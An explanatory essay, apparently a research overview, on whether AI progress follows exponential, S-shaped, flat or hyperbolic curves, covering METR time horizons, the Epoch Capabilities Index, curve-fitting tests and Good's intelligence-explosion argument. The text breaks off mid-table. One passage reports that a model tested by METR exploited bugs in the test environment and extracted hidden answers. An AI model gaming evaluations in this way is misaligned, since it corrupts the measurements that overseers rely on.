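# Accelerating curves, S-curves and flat trends as models of AI progress, and what they imply for an intelligence explosion

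## The curves, and what an intelligence explosion would require

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability in which AI systems improve AI systems. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades people could argue about it only in the abstract. Several research groups now measure how capable AI systems are and plot the results over time. Much of the argument is now about whether those charts show progress accelerating, slowing or about to stop.

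The best-known chart comes from METR, a research non-profit that times skilled people on software tasks and then gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes skilled people when the system has a 50% chance of completing it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

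METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found exponential growth: the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for fifteen leading systems. In that fit, the rise was steepest on 6 June 2025 and had already begun to slow. A second, more complex version of the curve gives much the same numbers as METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off. The data are also compatible with a flat line from the last point onward, as any past data would be.

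The three curves lead to very different forecasts. METR extrapolated the exponential and predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. If progress follows an S-curve, the gains eventually run out, and how much that matters depends on how capable AI is by then. If the trend is flat, the next systems will be about as good as today's. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats it as an open question whether progress will soon plateau near human level or continue to systems that outperform large groups of people.

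Ge and colleagues set out to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to settle the question, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the statistics behind each time horizon don't use release dates. The exponential in the chart is therefore purely a pattern in the results, and no theory explains why it should continue.

### Slope, curvature, growth rate and doubling time

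A lot of confusion about "acceleration" comes from mixing up curvature and growth rate. The slope is how fast a quantity is rising now. The curvature is whether the slope itself is rising, constant or falling. The growth rate is the slope divided by the current level, which equals the slope of the logarithm, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. Here is an invented score, read once a year:

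| Year | Level | Slope (rise over the next year) | Curvature (change in slope) | Growth rate | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | – | 50% | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 150 | 60 | +10 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 210 | 70 | +10 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| 3 | 280 | 80 | +10 | 29% | 2.8 years |

The score in this table rises by more each year, so its line bends upward on a chart with a linear scale. But its percentage growth rate falls each year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Someone could therefore correctly describe progress as speeding up or slowing down, depending on which measure they use.

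### Five curves

Five simple curves cover most claims about AI progress. In the equations, x is the level, t is time, x₀ is the starting level, c and k are positive constants, and K is the ceiling, the level at which an S-curve flattens.

| Curve | Equation | Shape | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | dx/dt = 0 | Horizontal: x = x₀ | Zero |
| Straight-line | dx/dt = c | Equal rises in equal times: x = x₀ + ct | c/x, falling towards zero |
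| Exponential | dx/dt = kx | Equal doublings in equal times: x = x₀e^(kt) | k, constant |
| Logistic (S-curve) | dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K) | Nearly exponential at first, steepest at K/2, level at K | k(1 − x/K), falling from the start |
| Hyperbolic | dx/dt = kx² | x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), infinite at t = 1/(kx₀) | kx, rising without limit |

A flat trend has stopped rising, while a straight-line trend keeps adding the same amount every year. People sometimes call a straight-line trend "flat" because its slope doesn't change, but this is misleading. The world airspeed record is flat. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, puts it at about 3,500 km/h, where it has stayed because no one has been willing to pay for a better technology.

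The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is rising in a straight line. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single number for each model. The units are arbitrary and the scale has no maximum, so scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, from 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is nearly three doublings a year, so the same progress can be linear on one measure and exponential on the other.

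An exponential has a constant doubling time, equal to ln 2 divided by the growth rate k. If the growth rate keeps rising, so that doublings get shorter, the growth is superexponential. The standard example is the hyperbola, whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth of this kind is called singular. For example, if the first doubling takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes these numbers from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 considered AI researchers running on chips that they kept making faster.

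Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The usual view is that the formula stops matching reality before the date when it would give an infinite value. A hyperbola could still accurately describe a short period in which capability rises very far, just as an exponential can describe the early spread of an epidemic that later runs out of people to infect.

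### Why a logistic curve looks exponential

The logistic equation, dx/dt = kx − kx²/K, adds a damping term to ordinary exponential growth. The first term is the exponential growth. The second is tiny by comparison while x is far below the ceiling K, and nearly cancels the first as x approaches K. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, k(1 − x/K), which falls whenever x rises and so falls from the start. A logistic curve therefore has no strictly exponential phase, only a stretch in which the growth rate falls too little to notice.

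With a ceiling of 100, a starting level of 1 and k at 0.7 a year, the first doubling takes about a year.

| Time | Logistic | Exponential with the same start | Logistic doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 3.4 years | 10 | 11 | 13 months |
| 6.6 years | 50 | 99 | 24 months |

After a tenfold rise, the two curves are at 10 and 11, and the doubling time has lengthened by about a month. Nobody would spot either difference from a handful of noisy measurements. The last row shows the inflection point, where the slope stops rising and starts to fall, which on a logistic curve is always at half the ceiling. On a chart with a linear scale, the line bends upward until that point, even though the growth rate has by then fallen to half its initial value.

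The inflection date of a logistic curve therefore also implies a ceiling. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of around 110 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August. A logistic curve with its inflection point in June 2025, as in the simpler fit by Ge and colleagues, should therefore level off at very roughly four hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime, which complicates the comparison, but that particular S-curve looks badly wrong.

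This doesn't rule out an S-curve with a higher ceiling. METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It sees no slowing in its data, and with only the left-hand side of the curve to work from, small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). In his essay, Alexander accepts the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (another word for S-curves), but he objects to the habit of assuming that the bend will arrive just when someone analyses the trend.

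### Good's argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, not from any of these charts. In an essay with an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) proposed teaching a machine "its own construction" and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage. The 1965 argument goes as follows.

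1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and after enough rounds human intelligence is far behind.

Good left the repetition in step 4 implicit, as Ord notes, though most of the argument depends on it. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, a prediction that the writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't refute his argument, which is about what happens if such a machine is built.

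An intelligence explosion would first require AI that can do AI research. Good's definition requires more, since a machine could be excellent at designing AI and poor at many other things. The process can also start partially. Ord counts cases in which people still do almost all of the work. His examples of early steps include AI systems that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and that help write the code for new AI systems.

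The gains also have to compound. Suppose a system starts at a level of 100 and its first round of self-improvement adds 10. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the level never passes 120, even though AI is improving AI in every round. If every round instead adds 10% and rounds take equal time, growth is exponential, and if the percentage rises from round to round, growth is superexponential. Formal models express this with a returns exponent, which sets how strongly current capability drives further improvement. Some also include a generation time, which is how long one round takes.

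And there has to be room to grow. Strong compounding achieves little if the ceiling is just above the level at which it begins.

The most common objection to Good is that no exponential lasts forever. This is true, but it refutes little without an estimate of how high the ceiling is. An epidemic follows an S-curve and can still infect most of a population. A ceiling a thousand times above today's level leaves room for ten doublings. Ord sketches an intelligence explosion as one long S-curve: exponential growth at the speed of human research, then a superexponential stretch as AI takes over the work and shortens each round, then a faster exponential at machine speed, and finally a levelling off. Genewein and colleagues also expect that frictions would bend hyperbolic growth into an S-shape long before any singularity, but they say nobody knows at what point the frictions would set in for AI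 research.

A steep slope alone doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is under way, since heavy spending can also make a slope steep. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year, investment in computing hardware by 2.5 times, and the efficiency of AI algorithms by 3 times. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 11 times a year. In principle, human engineers and their investors could produce all of that growth without any AI system contributing to the research.

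A single invention can also make a curve steeper. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI puts the rate at 6 points a year for models without that training. An increase this large is important, but it could come from one good technique that people invented and whose gains will run out. Evidence for an explosion would have to show that better AI speeds up AI research, and that the growth rate rises as a result.

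Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems that "far surpass" humanity as a whole. Such an explosion depends on the current slope of the AI progress curve, whether that slope is rising, and how far the curve is below its ceiling.

### The order of the steps

Judging a claim about an intelligence explosion has to begin with the measure and its scale, because the same progress can be a straight line in ECI points and an exponential in time horizons. The next step is to test whether progress on that scale is speeding up, steady or stopping. An analyst can then fit an S-curve, see how precisely the data determine its ceiling, and check the result against past technologies and past forecasts about them. Early data tend to be compatible with a wide range of ceilings, in which case the analyst can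 estimate the ceiling from its causes, such as the supply of computing power and training data. The feedback from AI that does AI research needs a separate model, which the analyst can then test by looking for signs of that feedback in real data. The last step is to combine slope, curvature and ceiling into one judgement.

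## Choosing a measure and a scale

Whether a curve bends upward depends partly on the vertical axis. Suppose a quantity A rises over time, and someone plots its logarithm B instead. If A′ is the slope of A and A″ its curvature, the curvature of B is

B″ = A″/A − (A′/A)²

For a positive measure y, the second derivative of ln y is y″/y − (y′/y)². The first term has the same sign as the curvature of y, and the second subtracts the square of the growth rate. A curve that bends upward on a linear scale can therefore bend downward on a log scale.

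| A at time t | A itself | Logarithm of A |
|---|---|---|
| t² | Bends upward | Bends downward |
| e^t | Bends upward | Straight line |
| 1/(10 − t), up to t = 10 | Bends upward | Bends upward |

A logarithmic scale is only one choice. For any series that keeps rising, one way of stretching the axis produces a straight line, and others produce a curve that bends up or down. A claim that AI progress is accelerating therefore means little unless equal distances on the axis represent equal amounts of something. Claims that a trend is flat are safer, because a level that has stopped rising looks flat on every scale.

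### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps stand for equal amounts, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 0°C is only the freezing point of water, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale has a true zero, which makes it meaningful to say that one value is twice another. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero. On it, 10°C is 283 and 20°C is 293, which is only 3.5% hotter.

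Measuring curvature requires at least an interval scale, while growth rates and doubling times require a ratio scale. The ECI has an arbitrary zero, so a model that scores 162 is not "18% more capable" than one that scores 137, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

Even in chess, which has unusually good scales, the same progress can be described as linear or exponential. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each player a strength, such that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If a program gains 100 Elo points a year, its rating rises linearly, while its strength is multiplied by about 1.8 each year. Ord notes that papers often contrast "linear" progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere, when they could equally have called the chess progress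 exponential.

### Benchmark percentages

Most benchmark scores are the percentage of tasks that a model solves. The score can't pass 100%, so if AI keeps improving, every such benchmark eventually produces an S-curve, even if the improvement is speeding up.

How fast the score climbs also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI compares two that it rates as equally difficult: WeirdML, which tests machine-learning skills, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI, so the same progress would look more sudden on ARC-AGI.

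*A benchmark is a sensor* attributes the difference to how widely the questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, the benchmark separates models precisely, but only near that level of ability. A wider spread of difficulty covers more of the range, but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the measurement noisier.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to 100% that their scores don't show which is better. A model ten times better would get almost the same score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar interactive puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench.

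Even a near-perfect score can depend on the test conditions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a specialised harness (the software that connects a model to its task), but 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, warns that saturating it doesn't prove general intelligence, because closed puzzles leave out much of the open-ended real world.

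### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI gets around saturation by linking easy and hard benchmarks through the models that have taken both. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all the values of C, D and α together from the table of scores, then rescales the result so that, by convention, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

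The link function σ determines how much capability a gain in score is worth. If α is 1, then going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% each count as one unit of capability. Other S-shaped functions can fit benchmark scores about as well as σ, and they would change the size of the steps between models while mostly preserving the order. The formula also assumes that all benchmarks have the same shape of curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the scores determine little more than a ranking of the models.

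Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about needn't be linear in ECI points. This is a sensible way to set up an index, but the equal steps come from the assumptions of its statistical model, and nobody has checked them against an independent measure of capability.

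METR recently estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) treats this as strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. But the factor of two is a ratio of slopes on the ECI, so it shows that progress has doubled in speed only if ECI points are equal steps in capability.

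The index also has more ordinary problems. Developers may publish only their best results, although Epoch AI limits the resulting bias by running its own tests and using independent ones. New results for other models can also change a model's score. Anthropic's own version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

### METR's time horizon

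METR's time horizon comes from a logistic regression, which fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes skilled people, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its probability of success is 50%), and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes.

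This is the ECI formula with log h as capability and log t as difficulty. METR reports h rather than log h, so if capability rises linearly, the reported horizon rises exponentially. Unlike the ECI, the time horizon has a true zero and a unit that people understand. It is a ratio scale for the length of tasks, though not necessarily for intelligence.

The biggest practical problem is a shortage of long tasks. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more and none takes more than 30. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because there were too few tasks of that length to show where a strong model starts to fail.

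With so little data at the top, details of the method have large effects. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this could only add successes. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 35%. METR's rough correction for errors in the human times lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%.

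Models can also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or extracted hidden answers. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with automatic scoring. A note by one of the original METR paper's main authors says that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceive screens poorly. It also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over, since a more capable model may fail in more complicated ways.

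METR extended its task set in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra finished tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did much worse on new tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A week-long horizon on software tasks therefore can't be used to measure how well models do AI research as a whole.

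### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of computing power behind a model, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. A new algorithm that needs half as much computing power for the same result doubles effective compute, just as twice as many chips would. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows by a factor of about 11 each year, which combines the effects of hardware, investment and algorithms.

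Effective compute is measured on a ratio scale and has no ceiling at 100%. But it measures what goes into AI, and capability may not rise in proportion. *METR Time Horizons* notes that time horizons have historically grown more slowly than effective compute. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current kinds of AI good at everything, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. On other tasks, performance might level off.

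### The same three models on two scales

GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have published values on both the ECI and METR's time horizon, allowing a direct comparison of the two.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 126 | 150 | 156 | +24 points | +6 points |
| 50% time horizon | 3.5 min | 214 min | 719 min | +210 min | +505 min |
| Doublings of the horizon | – | – | – | 5.9 | 1.7 |
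| ECI points per doubling | – | – | – | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two horizons. For the first step, this is log₂(214/3.5), or about 5.9. Dividing 24 points by 5.9 gives about 4 points per doubling.

On the ECI, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is a quarter as big as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On time horizon, it is more than twice as big if measured in minutes, but about 30% as big if measured in doublings. So most of the apparent conflict between the two measures disappears when both use a logarithmic scale.

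The fall from 4.0 to 3.4 points per doubling could suggest that the horizon has started to grow faster relative to the ECI, though the horizon values come from two versions of METR's method. Those for GPT-4 and GPT-5 date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and only the value for Opus 4.6 includes that correction. If the correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by the full 20%, the second step would be 2.1 doublings, at 2.9 points each.

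The choice of tasks makes an even bigger difference. Without the tasks METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by only 5–10%. The second step is then about one doubling, worth 6 points. On METR's older set of tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes. The first step is then worth 5.1 points per doubling, close to the 5 points Epoch AI reported when it launched the index. A conversion rate that ranges from 3 to 6 points per doubling is good enough for rough comparisons but far too imprecise to detect a change in trend.

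### The case that there is no good axis

Some sceptics conclude that there is no good scale for the vertical axis of a graph of AI capability. They argue that a test score is linked to general capability only indirectly, through the skill the test is supposed to measure. Loose links between score and skill, and between skill and general capability, are enough to show that one model is probably better than another, but both links must be almost exact to show how much better. Typing speed, for example, has a ratio scale, but someone who types twice as fast isn't twice as good a writer.

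Sceptics worry that the time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty. Most adults can do a multiplication in seconds but would need years of study to answer a question from a doctoral maths exam. If task times do rise this way, steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons, and that growth would reflect how long tasks take people as much as how AI improves. Treating minutes as units of capability also has a strange consequence. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 one of about twelve, so a single version update would have added more capability than all the AI research before it.

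Another objection is that people build benchmarks to suit current models. The METR note describes making tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Around 2024, developers introduced reasoning models, and benchmark designers produced many new tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding. On the ECI, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The makeup of METR's set also changes, since its shortest tasks come from a different collection than most of the longer ones. Changes like these could make a steady trend appear to speed up. The ECI and the time horizon both show faster progress since 2024, but if they share this flaw, their agreement is weaker evidence that progress really sped up.

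The size of this effect is unclear. The ECI formula already allows benchmarks to differ in steepness, so the distortion would have to come from something the formula leaves out, such as differences in the shape of the curves or in the skills that newer benchmarks test. The explanation is still plausible, and nobody has ruled it out.

The sceptics are right that "AI capability" in general has no agreed unit. This is a serious problem for judging whether general capability is accelerating. It matters less for narrower questions, such as how much customers pay for AI or how much engineering work it replaces, because the answers can be measured in money or hours. The sceptics consider economic measures the least bad option, though these also depend on prices, competition and how quickly companies adopt the technology.

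### What survives a change of scale

Ord offers a partial reply. If a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does so at the same date, so singular growth stays singular on a logarithmic scale. Superexponential growth may not remain superexponential on that scale. For example, e^(e^t) grows superexponentially, but its logarithm is e^t, an ordinary exponential, and the logarithm of that is a straight line.

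Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If growth is singular on one measure, it is also singular on any similar measure. Theorists of intelligence explosions can therefore ask whether a model of the feedback leads to a singularity without first settling how to measure intelligence.

A quantity that reaches infinity in a finite time can be hard to recognize on a chart, even one with a logarithmic scale. For example, 100/(10 − t), with t in years, reaches infinity after ten years. Its base-10 logarithm starts at 1 and is still only 5 about nine hours before the end. Real data would show at most the early part of such a curve.

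One measure of progress can reach infinity while another stays finite. Ord's example is the average time between a system's mistakes. A system that makes a mistake in 1% of its tasks averages 100 tasks per mistake, and one with a rate of 0.1% averages 1,000. If the error rate then falls from 0.1% to zero, the average becomes infinite, although reliability has only risen from 99.9% to 100%. Ord borrows the physics term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. Physicists took decades to establish that the singularity at the edge of a black hole in Schwarzschild's equations was a coordinate singularity.

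METR's time horizon could behave the same way. A system with an infinite horizon could reliably do the kinds of task in METR's set, however long they were. It could still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another system might solve harder problems with much less computing power. METR accepts in its note that there is a good argument that human-level general AI would have an infinite horizon, so that horizons must eventually grow superexponentially. The horizon could therefore bend sharply upward even if AI had not sped up AI research.

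*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon differently, by comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with METR's human testers, and gets an absurdly large result of more than 800,000 years. The result depends heavily on how well the testers did. If better-motivated people could perform about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same method would give a horizon of 35.9 minutes.

### Choosing an axis

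Anyone who claims that progress is accelerating should state the scale. The horizon can rise by more minutes each month without doubling more quickly, and only faster doubling implies superexponential growth.

It's also best to pick a measure close to the decision at hand. A company deciding which software tasks to give to AI can use METR's horizon as a rough guide, but records of its own projects would be better. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. He acknowledges that he uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. For an intelligence explosion, the most relevant quantity is how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's note says that working this out from a time horizon would require data on how long people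 spend giving instructions, waiting and checking the output.

Anyone who finds a bend in one measure should look for it in a second that is as independent of the first as possible. The ECI and METR's horizon are only partly independent, since both use the same kind of formula and rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers. Company records of how much work AI completes would be a stronger check on either, because they don't depend on a benchmark designer's choice of tasks.

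## Testing whether progress is speeding up, steady or stopping

After choosing a scale, an analyst can test for acceleration in three steps.

1. List candidate curves, including some that keep a steady pace, some that speed up and some that slow down.
2. Fit each curve to the early data only.
3. Extend the fitted curves and see which one comes closest to the later data.

Skipping the third step and simply choosing the curve that passes closest to all the points favours flexible curves. A quadratic, a + bt + ct², has one more adjustable number than a straight line, a + bt. When c is zero, the quadratic is a straight line, so the best quadratic always fits at least as well as the best line, even if its bend only reflects noise.

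Epoch AI's ECI scores provide a small example. Six reasoning models in a row set a new record between September 2024 and August 2025, from o1-mini to GPT-5, and seven more had done so by June 2026. The table shows the results of fitting a line and a quadratic to the first six scores and extending both.

| Curve | Typical error on the first six | Typical error on the next seven | Prediction for June 2026 (actual score: 162.5) |
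|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.9 points | 1.2 points | 162.1 |
| Quadratic | 0.8 points | 5.9 points | 152.5 |

The quadratic bends downward mostly because o1 improved so much on o1-mini at the start. In August 2025 it would have supported a claim that progress was slowing and that scores would peak the following April. The line predicted later scores much better, though with only six points its near-perfect prediction for June was partly luck. Epoch AI also revises old scores as new results come in, so an analyst in August 2025 would have had slightly different numbers.

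### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study from April, applied this kind of test to four measures. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third combined several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth came from WeirdML V2, a later version of the machine-learning benchmark. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each, where y is the score and t is time:

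| Curve | Formula | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a breakpoint | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by equal amounts |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, and faster for larger p |
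| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at t₀ |

The time horizon was already on a log scale, so a single line represents exponential growth in the horizon measured in minutes, and the exponential curve represents double exponential growth. Epoch AI allowed the last five curves to bend only upward, so the study could compare steady progress with several kinds of acceleration but did not test for an S-curve.

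Epoch AI scored the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of models from the following six months. It then added one more model to the fitting data and predicted the next six months, repeating this to the end of the series. The error for each window was the root mean square, √(average of (actual − predicted)²), which penalises large misses heavily. Epoch AI had chosen six-month forecasts in advance as its main test, because longer ones would have left too little data to check them against.

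In a small dataset, one curve can win by chance, so Epoch AI repeated the comparison many times, leaving out one model or one block of days each time. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these repeats. This is a rough check of how stable the ranking is, not a formal significance test.

On three of the four measures, there was strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single line from 2023 onward. Treating reasoning and non-reasoning models separately gave the best fit across those three. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On any one measure, several upward-bending curves fit about as well as this split, so the study doesn't establish a precise growth rate.

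A single line, with no change in slope, fitted the WeirdML data best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training for those conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change. The measures that did show acceleration mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have accelerated as much.

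Cross-validation protects against curves that are too flexible, but not against hindsight in choosing which curves to test. By April 2026, researchers knew that reasoning models had arrived in late 2024 and that scores had jumped. The reasoning split was a sensible candidate with a plausible cause, but nobody had proposed it as a forecast in 2023.

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, fitted two connected lines to 17 record-setting ECI scores. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI compared this fit with a single line using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. It is AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability of the data under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better, and the two lines scored 43.6 against 48.8 for one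 line, which makes them about 13 times better supported. Resampling the data gave speed-ups of 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential, so this analysis can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

The April 2024 breakpoint comes before the first reasoning models, which were released that September. This is probably because the method required the two lines to meet. In Epoch AI's more recent trends, the line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models and rises 8 points a year faster. If extended backwards, the lines cross about seven months before the reasoning line starts. A method that doesn't allow a jump will therefore tend to date the change too early.

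### A single step or continuous acceleration

Suppose the time horizon starts doubling every four months and stays at that pace. Now suppose instead that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year, the horizon has grown 8-fold in the first case and about 10-fold in the second. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, so nobody could tell the two cases apart. After three years, the horizon has grown 512-fold in the first case and almost 4 million-fold in the second. In the second case, it reaches infinity four months later.

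A single step up makes any given capability level arrive sooner, but an intelligence explosion requires the growth rate to keep rising. The reasoning split describes a single step, while the quadratic, exponential and hyperbolic curves describe continuous acceleration. Epoch AI's data isn't enough to firmly distinguish between these models.

There is good reason to think the 2024 speed-up could fade. Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever produced the successful ones. Reinforcement learning was a small share of training at first. A developer who raises it from 1% to 50% of a fixed computing budget gets 50 times as much of it without buying more chips. After that, it can only double before it uses the whole budget. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this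 reason. Popst, in a comment on an online forum, makes a similar argument and adds that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help.

But a step doesn't rule out an explosion either. Continuous acceleration could consist of many separate inventions that arrive closer and closer together, and one invention can't show whether the next will come sooner.

### Trend rates since 2024

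METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times for three periods on its new set of tasks. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* lists later values from METR's results file, for models up to April 2026.

| Period | Doubling time in January 2026 | With models up to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full series, from 2019 | 196 days | 188 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 129 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | – |

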